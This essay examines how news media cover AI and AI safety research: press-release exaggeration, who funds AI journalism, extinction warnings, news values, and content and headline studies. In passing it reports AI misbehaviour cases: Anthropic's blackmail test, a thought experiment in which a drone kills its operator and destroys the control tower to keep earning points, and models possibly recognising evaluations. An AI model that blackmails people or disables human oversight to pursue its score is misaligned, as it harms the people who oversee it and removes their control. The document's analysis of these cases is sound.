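Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined whether exaggeration in health news starts with reporters or with the press releases they receive. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. Coders checked whether each release or story went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger claim about cause and effect when the research had found only a correlation, or drawing conclusions about people from work on animals, cells or simulations.

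| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it when the release had it | Share of news stories with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration the coders found was already in the press release, but reporters added some of their own, as the last column shows.

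The universities didn't seem to get much more coverage by exaggerating. At least one outlet covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the other two kinds of exaggeration were similar. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect got slightly more coverage than those without one, but there were too few of them to be sure. Press officers may therefore be exaggerating because they believe, mostly wrongly, that exaggeration attracts journalists and caveats put them off.

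Scientists usually help draft press releases and approve them before they go out, so Sumner and colleagues held scientists mostly responsible for exaggeration in the releases, along with competition between universities. They did not want readers to shift the blame from reporters to press officers. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said their own press releases were exaggerated.

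The study was correlational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A reporter who ignored the release might have drawn the same wrong conclusion from a suggestively written paper. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* again found a strong association for later releases, but the same doubt applies.

Facebook's negotiating chatbots fit this pattern, since the company's blog post was already more dramatic than the paper. Anthropic's blackmail test doesn't, because reporters dropped conditions that the company had stated. Repeating the health study on AI research would be harder, because Sumner and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers as their standard, whereas an AI company often publishes the finding, the announcement and the product together, before any outside review. The coders also needed three to four hours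 for each set of paper, release and news stories just to check whether the documents agreed, and a reporter who has an afternoon to write a story can rarely spend that long.

### Why researchers do or don't talk to reporters

Reporters can rely less on announcements if researchers are willing to talk to them. The academics Brennen and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to correct misunderstandings. David Hogg, a professor of AI at Leeds, wanted people to know how the technology works and what its limits are. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she liked to "myth-bust". Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, had come to see commenting on AI as part of his role.

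Safety researchers often have a further reason to talk to reporters, which is that much of their work makes a difference only if companies or governments act on it. A news story can reach legislators, investors and a company's own employees on the same day. One quotation can also change what a story is about. CNN's report on a suicide linked to ChatGPT mentioned the wider safety problem because one anonymous former OpenAI employee made the connection. An ordinary conversation with a reporter is also useful practice for AI company employees who think they may one day have to expose wrongdoing.

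Researchers who refuse interviews often fear being misquoted, or quoted accurately in support of something they don't believe. Conn's complaint about Slate's treatment of Stuart Russell suggests that the second fear has some basis. Some researchers ask to record the interview themselves and to be allowed to publish the recording. Others accept the risk because they expect most mistakes to be in background passages, such as a rushed explanation of how a language model works, rather than in the part they care about.

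Company staff risk their jobs if they speak without permission, and companies have little reason to let critics speak. This may be why former employees are such valuable sources. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, costs dominated in 56% of the articles that quoted a former employee and 30% of those that quoted someone currently at a company. Former employees may be freer to say what they already thought, but people who think badly of a company are also more likely to leave it.

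When researchers stay silent, reporters on deadline call someone else. Companies employ press officers to answer those calls, and journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they tend to return to sources who speak well and reply quickly.

### Who pays for AI journalism

Some reporters who cover AI now have outside funding too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, runs a one-year fellowship with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single reporting projects, according to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*.

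The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's funding is controversial because of who its donors are. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists among them Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which all fund work on extreme risks from AI. Several of the donors also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused donors sceptical of AI of paying to place reporters in major newsrooms, and said the reporters' stories amplified the donors' concerns.

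The dispute became public in late 2025. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that NBC News had broken a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about its content. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

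Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage and that fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy. He found it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some stories positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but he advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had taken a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

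OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which NBC should have included from the start. Finding out whether the funding changes what fellows write would require comparing their stories with those of colleagues on the same beat. Tani's impression that the work was varied is some evidence against a simple bias, but donors can also influence coverage by paying for more reporting on the subjects they consider important, even if they never mention a particular story.

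Funders' influence on AI journalism is about to grow. Tarbell aims to distribute at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Its first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast for the US public broadcaster NPR by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). NPR will separately receive $250,000. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement.

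AI companies give news organisations comparable sums. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft funded a local news project, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI had also given more than $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that the company would give the American Journalism Project another $5 million over two years, plus $3 million in credits for its technology. An OpenAI executive told Axios that such deals served the company's mission and were not a commercial necessity. OpenAI also agreed to fund Axios itself, paying for new newsrooms in four US cities, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). By then OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press and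 Le Monde.

Many of those ties are licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles. But The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission, and 60 publishers that together control more than 500 outlets have filed their own suit, one of the plaintiffs said in Truthout. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, noted that AI companies are financing newsrooms and signing data deals while many publishers accuse them of violating copyright.

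Publishers have a reason to go easy on AI companies they have licensing deals with and to make those they are suing look bad, but differences in coverage between such publishers don't prove that either motive is at work. In the 2021–22 sample, 43% of AI articles at the New York Times and 27% at the Wall Street Journal focused mainly on AI's downsides. That difference predates both the Times's lawsuit, filed in December 2023, and the 2024 deal between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns the Journal.

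### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies benefit from frightening people about their own products. He wrote the piece, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. When evidence of harm appeared, cigarette companies said that more research was needed, whereas AI executives, according to Kayser-Bril, talk about future catastrophes. This makes existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

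His evidence is mostly about timing. He cited US and European policy documents from before 2023 that did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Seconds later she praised the industry's voluntary rules. He wrote that within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

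Bode suggested that talk of doomsday also benefits the companies by exaggerating what their software can do, preparing the public for laws that protect established firms, and distancing executives from their own bad decisions. He thought that news organisations benefited too, because the subject brings clicks without requiring them to challenge the powerful. The media critic Jeff Jarvis complained that reporters treat the heads of AI companies as experts and even intellectuals. In *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, Downes (2026) found Jarvis's essay overstated and crude but "not wrong".

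Whether warnings about AI help the companies that give them is a separate question from whether they are sincere or true, and the evidence that they help is mixed. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which could attract investors. But Carma found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not brought it substantially more positive coverage than its rivals received in 2025. OpenAI has also fought some of the people who give these warnings, threatening critical nonprofits and complaining about who funds AI reporting. It would have had little reason to do so if every warning were good for business. Critics could plausibly answer that companies like warnings that lead to voluntary promises and dislike those that lead to regulation, but this is a narrower claim than that the warnings are marketing.

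Kayser-Bril himself doubted that executives had secretly agreed on a plan, and thought it more likely that they noticed the story was working and kept telling it. He also pointed out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year, but not of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who never signed it.

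The strongest objection to the marketing theory is that many people with nothing to sell give the same warning. The Future of Life Institute organised the March letter, and its signatories included the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The extinction statement of May 2023, which Kayser-Bril credited to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Bengio signed that too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google so he could speak freely about the risks. The marketing theory can't explain why people keep giving the warning after they leave the industry. Reporters should still check each academic's ties, since nine of the 12 researchers with the most press mentions in the 2019 study had strong links to industry.

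Bode tried to discredit one such person, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, by noting that he had worked there for only four months and offered no evidence. Those are reasons to give his testimony less weight, but they don't make it advertising for Anthropic. Bode also claimed that nobody was actually slowing down, but by then OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, which was a small step but still a sacrifice.

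Hinton and Bengio could be sincere in their extinction warnings and still be mistaken, as other researchers think they are. Reporters learn more by asking what the person giving a warning stands to lose. An executive who warns of extinction and then proposes voluntary rules risks very little, while one who asks for binding limits on the company's own models is offering to give something up. A reporter can check later whether the company supported those limits when a legislature proposed them.

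## How editors choose AI stories, and what the coverage contains

Newsrooms throw away most of what companies, researchers and campaigners send them. Media scholars call this selection gatekeeping. In a well-known 1950 study, David Manning White asked an editor at a newspaper in the American Midwest to spend a week saving every news agency report he rejected and writing down why. The editor, whom White called Mr Gates, used about a tenth of the material. He rejected some reports because he lacked space or they arrived too late, and others because he found them dull or thought they were propaganda.

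Rival newspapers often run the same stories, which personal taste can't explain. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge offered an explanation in a 1965 study of foreign news in four Norwegian newspapers. They listed 12 factors that make an event more likely to become news. These include being sudden, large, unexpected, negative and easy to interpret, fitting what readers already believe, involving powerful countries or famous people, and being easy to tell through individuals. An event that is weak on one factor can make up for it on another. Galtung and Ruge also predicted that journalists would distort stories by emphasising whatever had made the events newsworthy.

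Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge tested only a few of their proposed news values, and only on foreign crises. In 2001, Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill checked the list against more than a thousand stories in British national newspapers and found that it missed a good deal, including celebrity stories and good news. Their 2017 version has 15 news values, with additions including conflict, exclusivity, strong pictures and "shareability", or how likely people are to pass the story on. Lists like this are based on published stories, so they show what those stories have in common better than they explain why editors rejected others.

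### Which safety findings become news

A resignation has most of these qualities. It happens on a particular day, it sets one person against a powerful company, and a reporter can explain it without describing any research. A breach such as the attack on Hugging Face has a victim as well as famous companies. Much alignment research is about systems that nobody has built yet, and something that might happen years from now gives an editor no reason to run a story today. A striking test result is easier to cover because it has already happened, and the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test also included a threat and a secret affair.

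The test also resembled a story readers knew. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for the technology site Ars Technica, told Freethink that films about machines taking over had conditioned everyone to expect it. Galtung and Ruge called this kind of match with expectations "consonance", and it may be why headline writers used the word "rogue" so readily in July 2026.

Conflict can bring a safety message more coverage than years of repeating it. Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, according to the media-monitoring firm Carma. In Carma's report on that half-year, *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) attributed the rise to the company's disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI.

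News values are less useful for predicting which story will take off. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* compared three resignations. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Both resignations had much the same news values as Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, but only Coxon's became a major story. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thought that events such as the Hugging Face breach had by then made people outside the industry more attentive. That is plausible, but the same explanation could easily have been given for whichever resignation became a major story.

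Good news about safety tends to get little attention. In a 2024 essay for Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described a video call in which Waymo, the self-driving car company, told reporters that its cars had driven more than 7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in injury-causing crashes 75% less often than human drivers on the same roads. Another reporter told Lee he would write "something short that no one will want to read". Lee's own article also got little attention. But crashes involving self-driving cars get wide coverage, even when the self-driving car was not at fault.

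Alignment research has the same problem. If a team repeats the blackmail test with more realistic emails and none of the models blackmails anyone, an editor has no event to report. The result is also hard to interpret, because the models may be safer or may just have recognised the test. A training method that cuts harmful answers from 3% to 2% is progress, but it is neither sudden nor large. A failed replication may be the hardest result to get covered, because it appears months after the original story, probably without a press office to promote it, and corrects something most readers have forgotten.

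Readers therefore hear about the tests that AI systems fail without learning how many they pass. Lee criticized a Washington Post article for a similar gap. It reported that fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot software had "surged" but did not say how many miles people had driven with it switched on. He thought there were legitimate reasons to worry about Autopilot, but without the mileage nobody could tell whether the software made driving safer or more dangerous.

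### What reporters and editors say about their choices

People who cover AI describe many of the same preferences. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that the system "rewards what's new to the marketplace", and that being even a day late can hurt a story. She saw a lack of follow-up reporting on whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and what its drawbacks were. Those questions take longer to answer, and by then reporters have often moved on to the next release.

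Safety research needs follow-up coverage at least as much as products do. A few months after the release of Claude Opus 4, for example, a reporter could have asked whether anyone had repeated Apollo Research's tests on the final model.

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has described AI coverage as a cycle in which a new technology raises wild expectations, the media sort it into utopian or dystopian stories, and more nuanced reporting appears only after months. He also told Straight Arrow that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He thinks they focus on big model releases and underestimate the effects AI is already having.

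Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, thought that social media made the coverage repetitive because reporters whose feeds are all about one subject come to feel that the whole world is talking about it. He called the result a "swarming effect". If he is right, editors are partly copying one another, and ten outlets running a story is much weaker evidence of its importance than it seems. But Warzel also defended reporters, arguing that they have to ask about it when prominent people in AI say that their products will put most people out of work.

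Reporters do some of the selection before an editor sees anything. In his Asterisk essay, Lee wrote that a reporter pitching a technology as the next big thing has an obvious reason to exaggerate its importance, and then a reason not to ask too many sceptical questions, because a disappointing answer might kill the story and waste the work. He thought he had overstated the case in one of his own early features, on internet-connected household devices. Reporters investigating a big company face the opposite temptation, because giving the company the benefit of the doubt makes a duller story. So the same reporter could be too deferential to a start-up and unfair to an established company without having any fixed opinion of the industry.

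This would also help explain why coverage of technology companies has become more negative. Lee thought that once Google and Facebook were no longer start-ups, reporters began to treat them like oil and drug companies, which they mostly write about when something goes wrong. He doubted that journalists had turned against Silicon Valley in particular.

A surge in demand for AI stories can change what an editor is able to run. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, Brett Neely, who oversees the network's AI coverage, said the alarm of September 2026 had increased the pace of work and the interest from listeners and NPR's own news programmes. He didn't think it had changed how his team covered the subject, but the team did run more explanatory pieces. In one, the reporter Huo Jingnan looked at the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in. The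 evaluators said they were not getting enough time with the models, and the researchers she spoke to said that evaluation results poorly predict what a model will do in untested situations. A story with so little drama would probably have been harder to place in a quieter month.

Neely also admitted that his team had been slow to cover the Hugging Face breach. They did not grasp how serious it was when the first details came out, and took a few days to respond in a way he was happy with. The information had come out in pieces and was hard to understand. An editor who prefers alarming stories may still miss one that takes technical knowledge to recognise.

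When the interviewer asked Neely whether he ever felt that he was running "the doomer desk", he replied that the disruption from AI was already visible while many of the benefits were still somewhat theoretical. He also wanted his team to report on the harm people feel AI is doing now, not only on whether companies are building Skynet. Warzel similarly advised reporters to concentrate on what is possible today. This is a sensible way to treat loose speculation, but editors who applied it strictly would leave out much of alignment research, which tries to find problems before they hurt anyone.

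Editors also struggle to judge whether a warning is true. According to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), the journalists covering AI have little idea how serious the threat is because people in the industry can't agree about it. Editors can still ask where a claim came from and what else is known about it.

### The killer drone and Q*

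In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's online account of the conference quoted him describing a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. In his description, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. Because the operator sometimes stopped it from earning points, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

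By 1 June news outlets around the world were repeating the story. Vice reported in its headline that the drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. An Air Force spokeswoman then told Insider that the service had not run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The society added his correction to its account, and Vice corrected its article.

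The story had an official source, a death, a surprise and a plot familiar from films. Reporters had some excuse, since they were quoting a named officer from a respectable professional body's account. But the claim was about something the Air Force had done, so one call to its press office before publication would have exposed the problem.

The correction could also mislead people if they took it to mean that the danger was invented. Hamilton was illustrating a problem that researchers do study, that a system trained to maximise a score may do so in ways its designers didn't intend. Facebook's negotiating bots had done something similar, though harmlessly, when they drifted away from English. Hamilton said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may well be right, but a plausible outcome is much weaker evidence than a test result.

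The November 2023 reports about Q* failed in a different way. OpenAI had just brought back Sam Altman after its board fired him. Reuters reported that, before the firing, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. It identified the discovery as Q*, a system reportedly able to solve grade-school maths problems, but acknowledged that it had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Verge then reported, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received such a letter.

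Lee complained in Asterisk that the Reuters article gave readers no way to understand what Q* was. For instance, it did not mention research that OpenAI had published in May of that year on solving maths problems by breaking them into small steps. Lee used this and other published work to explain that OpenAI was probably building a system that could search through many possible solutions.

Unlike the drone story, the Q* story was about something real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that an OpenAI reasoning project, by then called Strawberry, had previously been called Q*. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and such models soon became central to the industry. But the original Q* article relied on a letter the reporters had not read to suggest a threat to humanity, and it left out published research that would have helped readers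 decide how worried to be.

### How positive the coverage is

Anecdotes can support either complaint about the press. To find out what is typical, researchers use content analysis, coding a sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results.

Most of this research found that press coverage of AI was positive rather than preoccupied with danger. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage. According to Nielsen, they found that most of the studies reported a strong increase in coverage, "largely positive evaluations" of the technology and a tendency to treat AI as an economic subject. Nielsen also cited a Canadian study which concluded that the press covered AI more as business news than as science, with very few critical voices. Brennen and his colleagues thought that UK coverage encouraged readers to expect AI to solve almost any problem.

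These findings support the deference hypothesis, but most of the studies predate the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT. An article can also be positive without being credulous, because some products do what their makers say.

Some early coverage of ChatGPT was darker. Freethink cited an analysis of UK headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensationalised and tended to warn of "impending dangers". Only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This is better evidence for the exaggeration hypothesis, but it covers only headlines from a few months. The other 87% were not necessarily alarming, since a headline can be neutral.

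### Which dangers get covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest count of AI harms reported in the news. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o summarised each negative impact of AI that an article described, and 16,312 articles had at least one. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of these impacts by hand to develop a set of categories, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest into those categories.

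| Kind of harm | Share of articles that described any harm | Share of all AI articles in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
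| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The percentages in the last column come from dividing the same counts by all 42,853 articles. An article can appear in several rows.

By this count, about one AI article in 36 described an existential danger. Economic harms alone were about three and a half times as common. On these figures, stories about extinction did not crowd out everything else, at least up to late 2024. But the figures don't show whether those stories were exaggerated, because the researchers, unlike Sumner and colleagues in their work on health news, did not compare the articles with the evidence behind them.

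The numbers are also rough. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of correct cases it found with the share of its finds that were correct, was only 0.60 out of 1. When the researchers checked its work on the 1,060 impacts, they judged 14.6% of its choices to be plainly wrong and many other mismatches to be defensible. They could also download only about a quarter of the articles they identified, because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Newspapers that rely on subscriptions, which are the most likely to have specialist AI reporters, are therefore probably underrepresented.

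The "existential" category is loose and includes wars, loss of control, and misaligned AI systems that work against human interests. The researchers left out six of their 12 categories, mainly because GPT-4o had coded them poorly. One of the six was system and operational risks, which covered malfunctions and safety failures and would have included many of the problems that safety researchers study.

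### Differences by country and politics

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared six countries using the same news database and period, so the two studies are not independent. Of its 31,252 articles, 12,385 described harm. GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It agreed much better with the human coders on these simpler categories, scoring 0.90. The table shows four of the seven categories as shares of each country's articles that described harm.

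| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

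The researchers suggested that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East might explain the attention to discrimination in South Africa and Israel. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a comparison of the UK, China and India that Nielsen summarised, which found that debates about AI reflected each country's existing hopes and fears.

Another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the US articles that described harm and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six countries. The category covers chatbots with weak safeguards as well as the end of humanity, so these shares are not directly comparable with the 7.2% for existential risk in the 27-country study.

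In the 27-country study, articles on harm mentioned existential dangers most often in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and least often in Africa. In Carma's figures for 2026, Europe was also the region where the press portrayed AI's risks as most severe. Sanchis found that coverage of risk elsewhere was generally moderate and not alarmist.

Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by politics using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check, though in the six-country study they did so only for the US. Among articles on harm, 43.1% of those from outlets rated right-biased covered malicious use, compared with 36.2% of those from outlets rated left-biased. Right-biased outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% against 24.9%), but covered socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (25.7% against 36.7%).

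Left-biased and right-biased outlets often used the same category for opposite complaints. Under malicious use, right-biased outlets worried that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-biased ones worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Under discrimination, the right wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, and the left wrote about a pregnant Black woman police arrested after a facial recognition error.

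In their safety coverage, left-biased outlets tended to write about systems that don't work well enough, such as chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break, while right-biased outlets tended to write about systems powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in right-biased outlets, but still in only 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets.

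Right-biased outlets published only about 460 of the 7,893 US articles, so one or two prolific outlets could account for much of the difference. Earlier findings on how much politics matters are also mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 UK study which found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, and a later study of UK headlines which found no strong polarisation.

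### Critical coverage that still assumes AI is inevitable

Counting harms can miss assumptions that run through a whole article. João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for such assumptions in AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's summary of their study, the three newspapers repeatedly treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, which the researchers called "open-ended technological inevitability". All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

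Magalhães said the results contradicted the common claim that journalism has systematically hyped AI. But he also thought that journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. How much space those people deserve is a political judgement that a content study can't settle. His point about inevitability is useful because critics tend to treat deference as one thing, when journalists can doubt everything a company claims about its product and still never ask whether the company should be building it.

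This study therefore gives each hypothesis some support. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is hardly promotional, and someone who thinks the danger is small would call it exaggeration. The assumption that AI is coming regardless suits companies that want to avoid limits on what they build. Because the researchers studied themes and did not count articles, the study can't show how common the comparison or the assumption was in the press as a whole.

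### Coverage in the first half of 2026

The most recent figures come from Carma's analysis of 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets in 45 markets published between January and June 2026. Sanchis reported that 47% were positive about AI, down from 57% in 2025, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Mentions of AI's opportunities still outnumbered mentions of its risks by about two to one. Carma is not an independent source, but it has no obvious motive to invent a decline in positive coverage.

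Much of the coverage was still about business. Sanchis listed productivity and business transformation as the dominant themes. Of the coverage of AI's business implications, 40% was about companies adopting AI and 22% was about investment. Coverage of both had become more negative. Reporters were asking whether the promised value had appeared, often mentioning redundancies in the same article. That is some of the follow-up that Porto missed, though it concerned businesses and not safety research.

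Among the risks that Carma tracked, job losses received the largest share of media attention at 20%, followed by misinformation at 19% and cybercrime at 18%. AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight, the leading risk in 2025, received 13%. AI's potential to help someone make biological or chemical weapons received only 1%, although the risk of biological weapons was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

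On balance, the report supports the deference hypothesis, but less strongly than Carma's 2025 figures did. Its sample ends just before the Hugging Face breach, and none of the other samples goes beyond 2024. None of these studies therefore covers September 2026, the period Bode was writing about when he accused the press of hyperventilating about doomsday.

Studies that count articles also give each one the same weight. Time magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted, would count as one article, the same as a short item about an office chatbot. A reader who remembers only the cover may believe that the press wrote about nothing but AI ending humanity.

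### The missing category

Almost none of these studies has a separate category for AI safety research, so it is harder to tell how much of the coverage is about it. Researchers code the harms an article describes, its tone or the people it quotes. An article about an evaluation in which a model behaved well may describe no harm, and both of Allaham and colleagues' studies would then have excluded it before counting risks. They would have included an article about the blackmail test, but counted it as a harm, in the same category as articles not based on research.

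Sanchis came closest to measuring how much attention the media gives safety research, with a breakdown of the topics in coverage of AI governance. Safety research made up 3% of that coverage in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026, when ethics made up 32% and regulation 22%. But Carma counted audits and testing separately, and their share rose from 6% to 17%. Testing is a large part of AI safety research, so 3% is almost certainly too low. Adding the two categories gives 20%, which is probably too high, because companies also audit ordinary business software for reasons that have little to do with preventing serious harm.

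## How competition for clicks shapes headlines

Content studies mostly measure articles, but many people see only the headline. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to recognise clickbait, reports that only 40% of news readers read past the headline. It also cites evidence that a misleading headline can affect what readers think of a subject even when the article doesn't support the headline.

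Reporters seldom write their own headlines, so a scientist who complains to the reporter about a bad one may be complaining to the wrong person. At a large outlet, the headline may be the work of a specialist who writes them for many stories, knows little about AI and hasn't spoken to the researchers.

### How a headline test works

Many outlets also test their headlines by randomly showing readers different headlines for the same story and comparing the click-through rates, the share of people shown each headline who click on it. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) describes how the Washington Post did this with software from the analytics company Chartbeat.

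The Post supplied two or more headlines for a story. The software showed each visitor one at random and used a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, to keep showing them the same one. As clicks came in, it showed the better-performing headline to more people. Once one headline led with 95% confidence, the software showed it to everyone. If there was no clear winner after 20 minutes, the Post used the headline with the highest click rate, so some winners probably led only by chance.

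The Post started 8,972 of these tests between March 2021 and December 2022, or about 14 a day. Upworthy, a website that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s, tested even more. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site then tested the most promising ones. Upworthy later let academics publish an archive of 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015, and most of what researchers know about headlines and clicks comes from that archive.

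### What gets clicks

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive to test whether negative words attract readers. They compared headlines for the same story, so differences between stories couldn't explain the results. After exclusions, they had 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had displayed 205 million times. A computer program counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

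In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness words did, but anger words had no clear effect and fear words slightly reduced clicks. This casts some doubt on the common view that outlets publish frightening AI headlines because fear gets clicks. However, the study measured fear by counting words from a list, which is a crude method. A headline such as "AI could end humanity" may frighten people without containing any of the listed words.

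*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive by a different method. It also found that negative words helped, but found no clear effect for positive words. Both teams registered their hypotheses before they saw most of the data, so it is unlikely that they searched the data for a striking result. But they studied the same website, so their agreement doesn't show that negative words help elsewhere.

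Matias (2024), one of the academics who published the archive, reported that Upworthy might not have assigned headlines properly at random in 22% of the tests. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages and may have shown every visitor the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Both teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly the same results.

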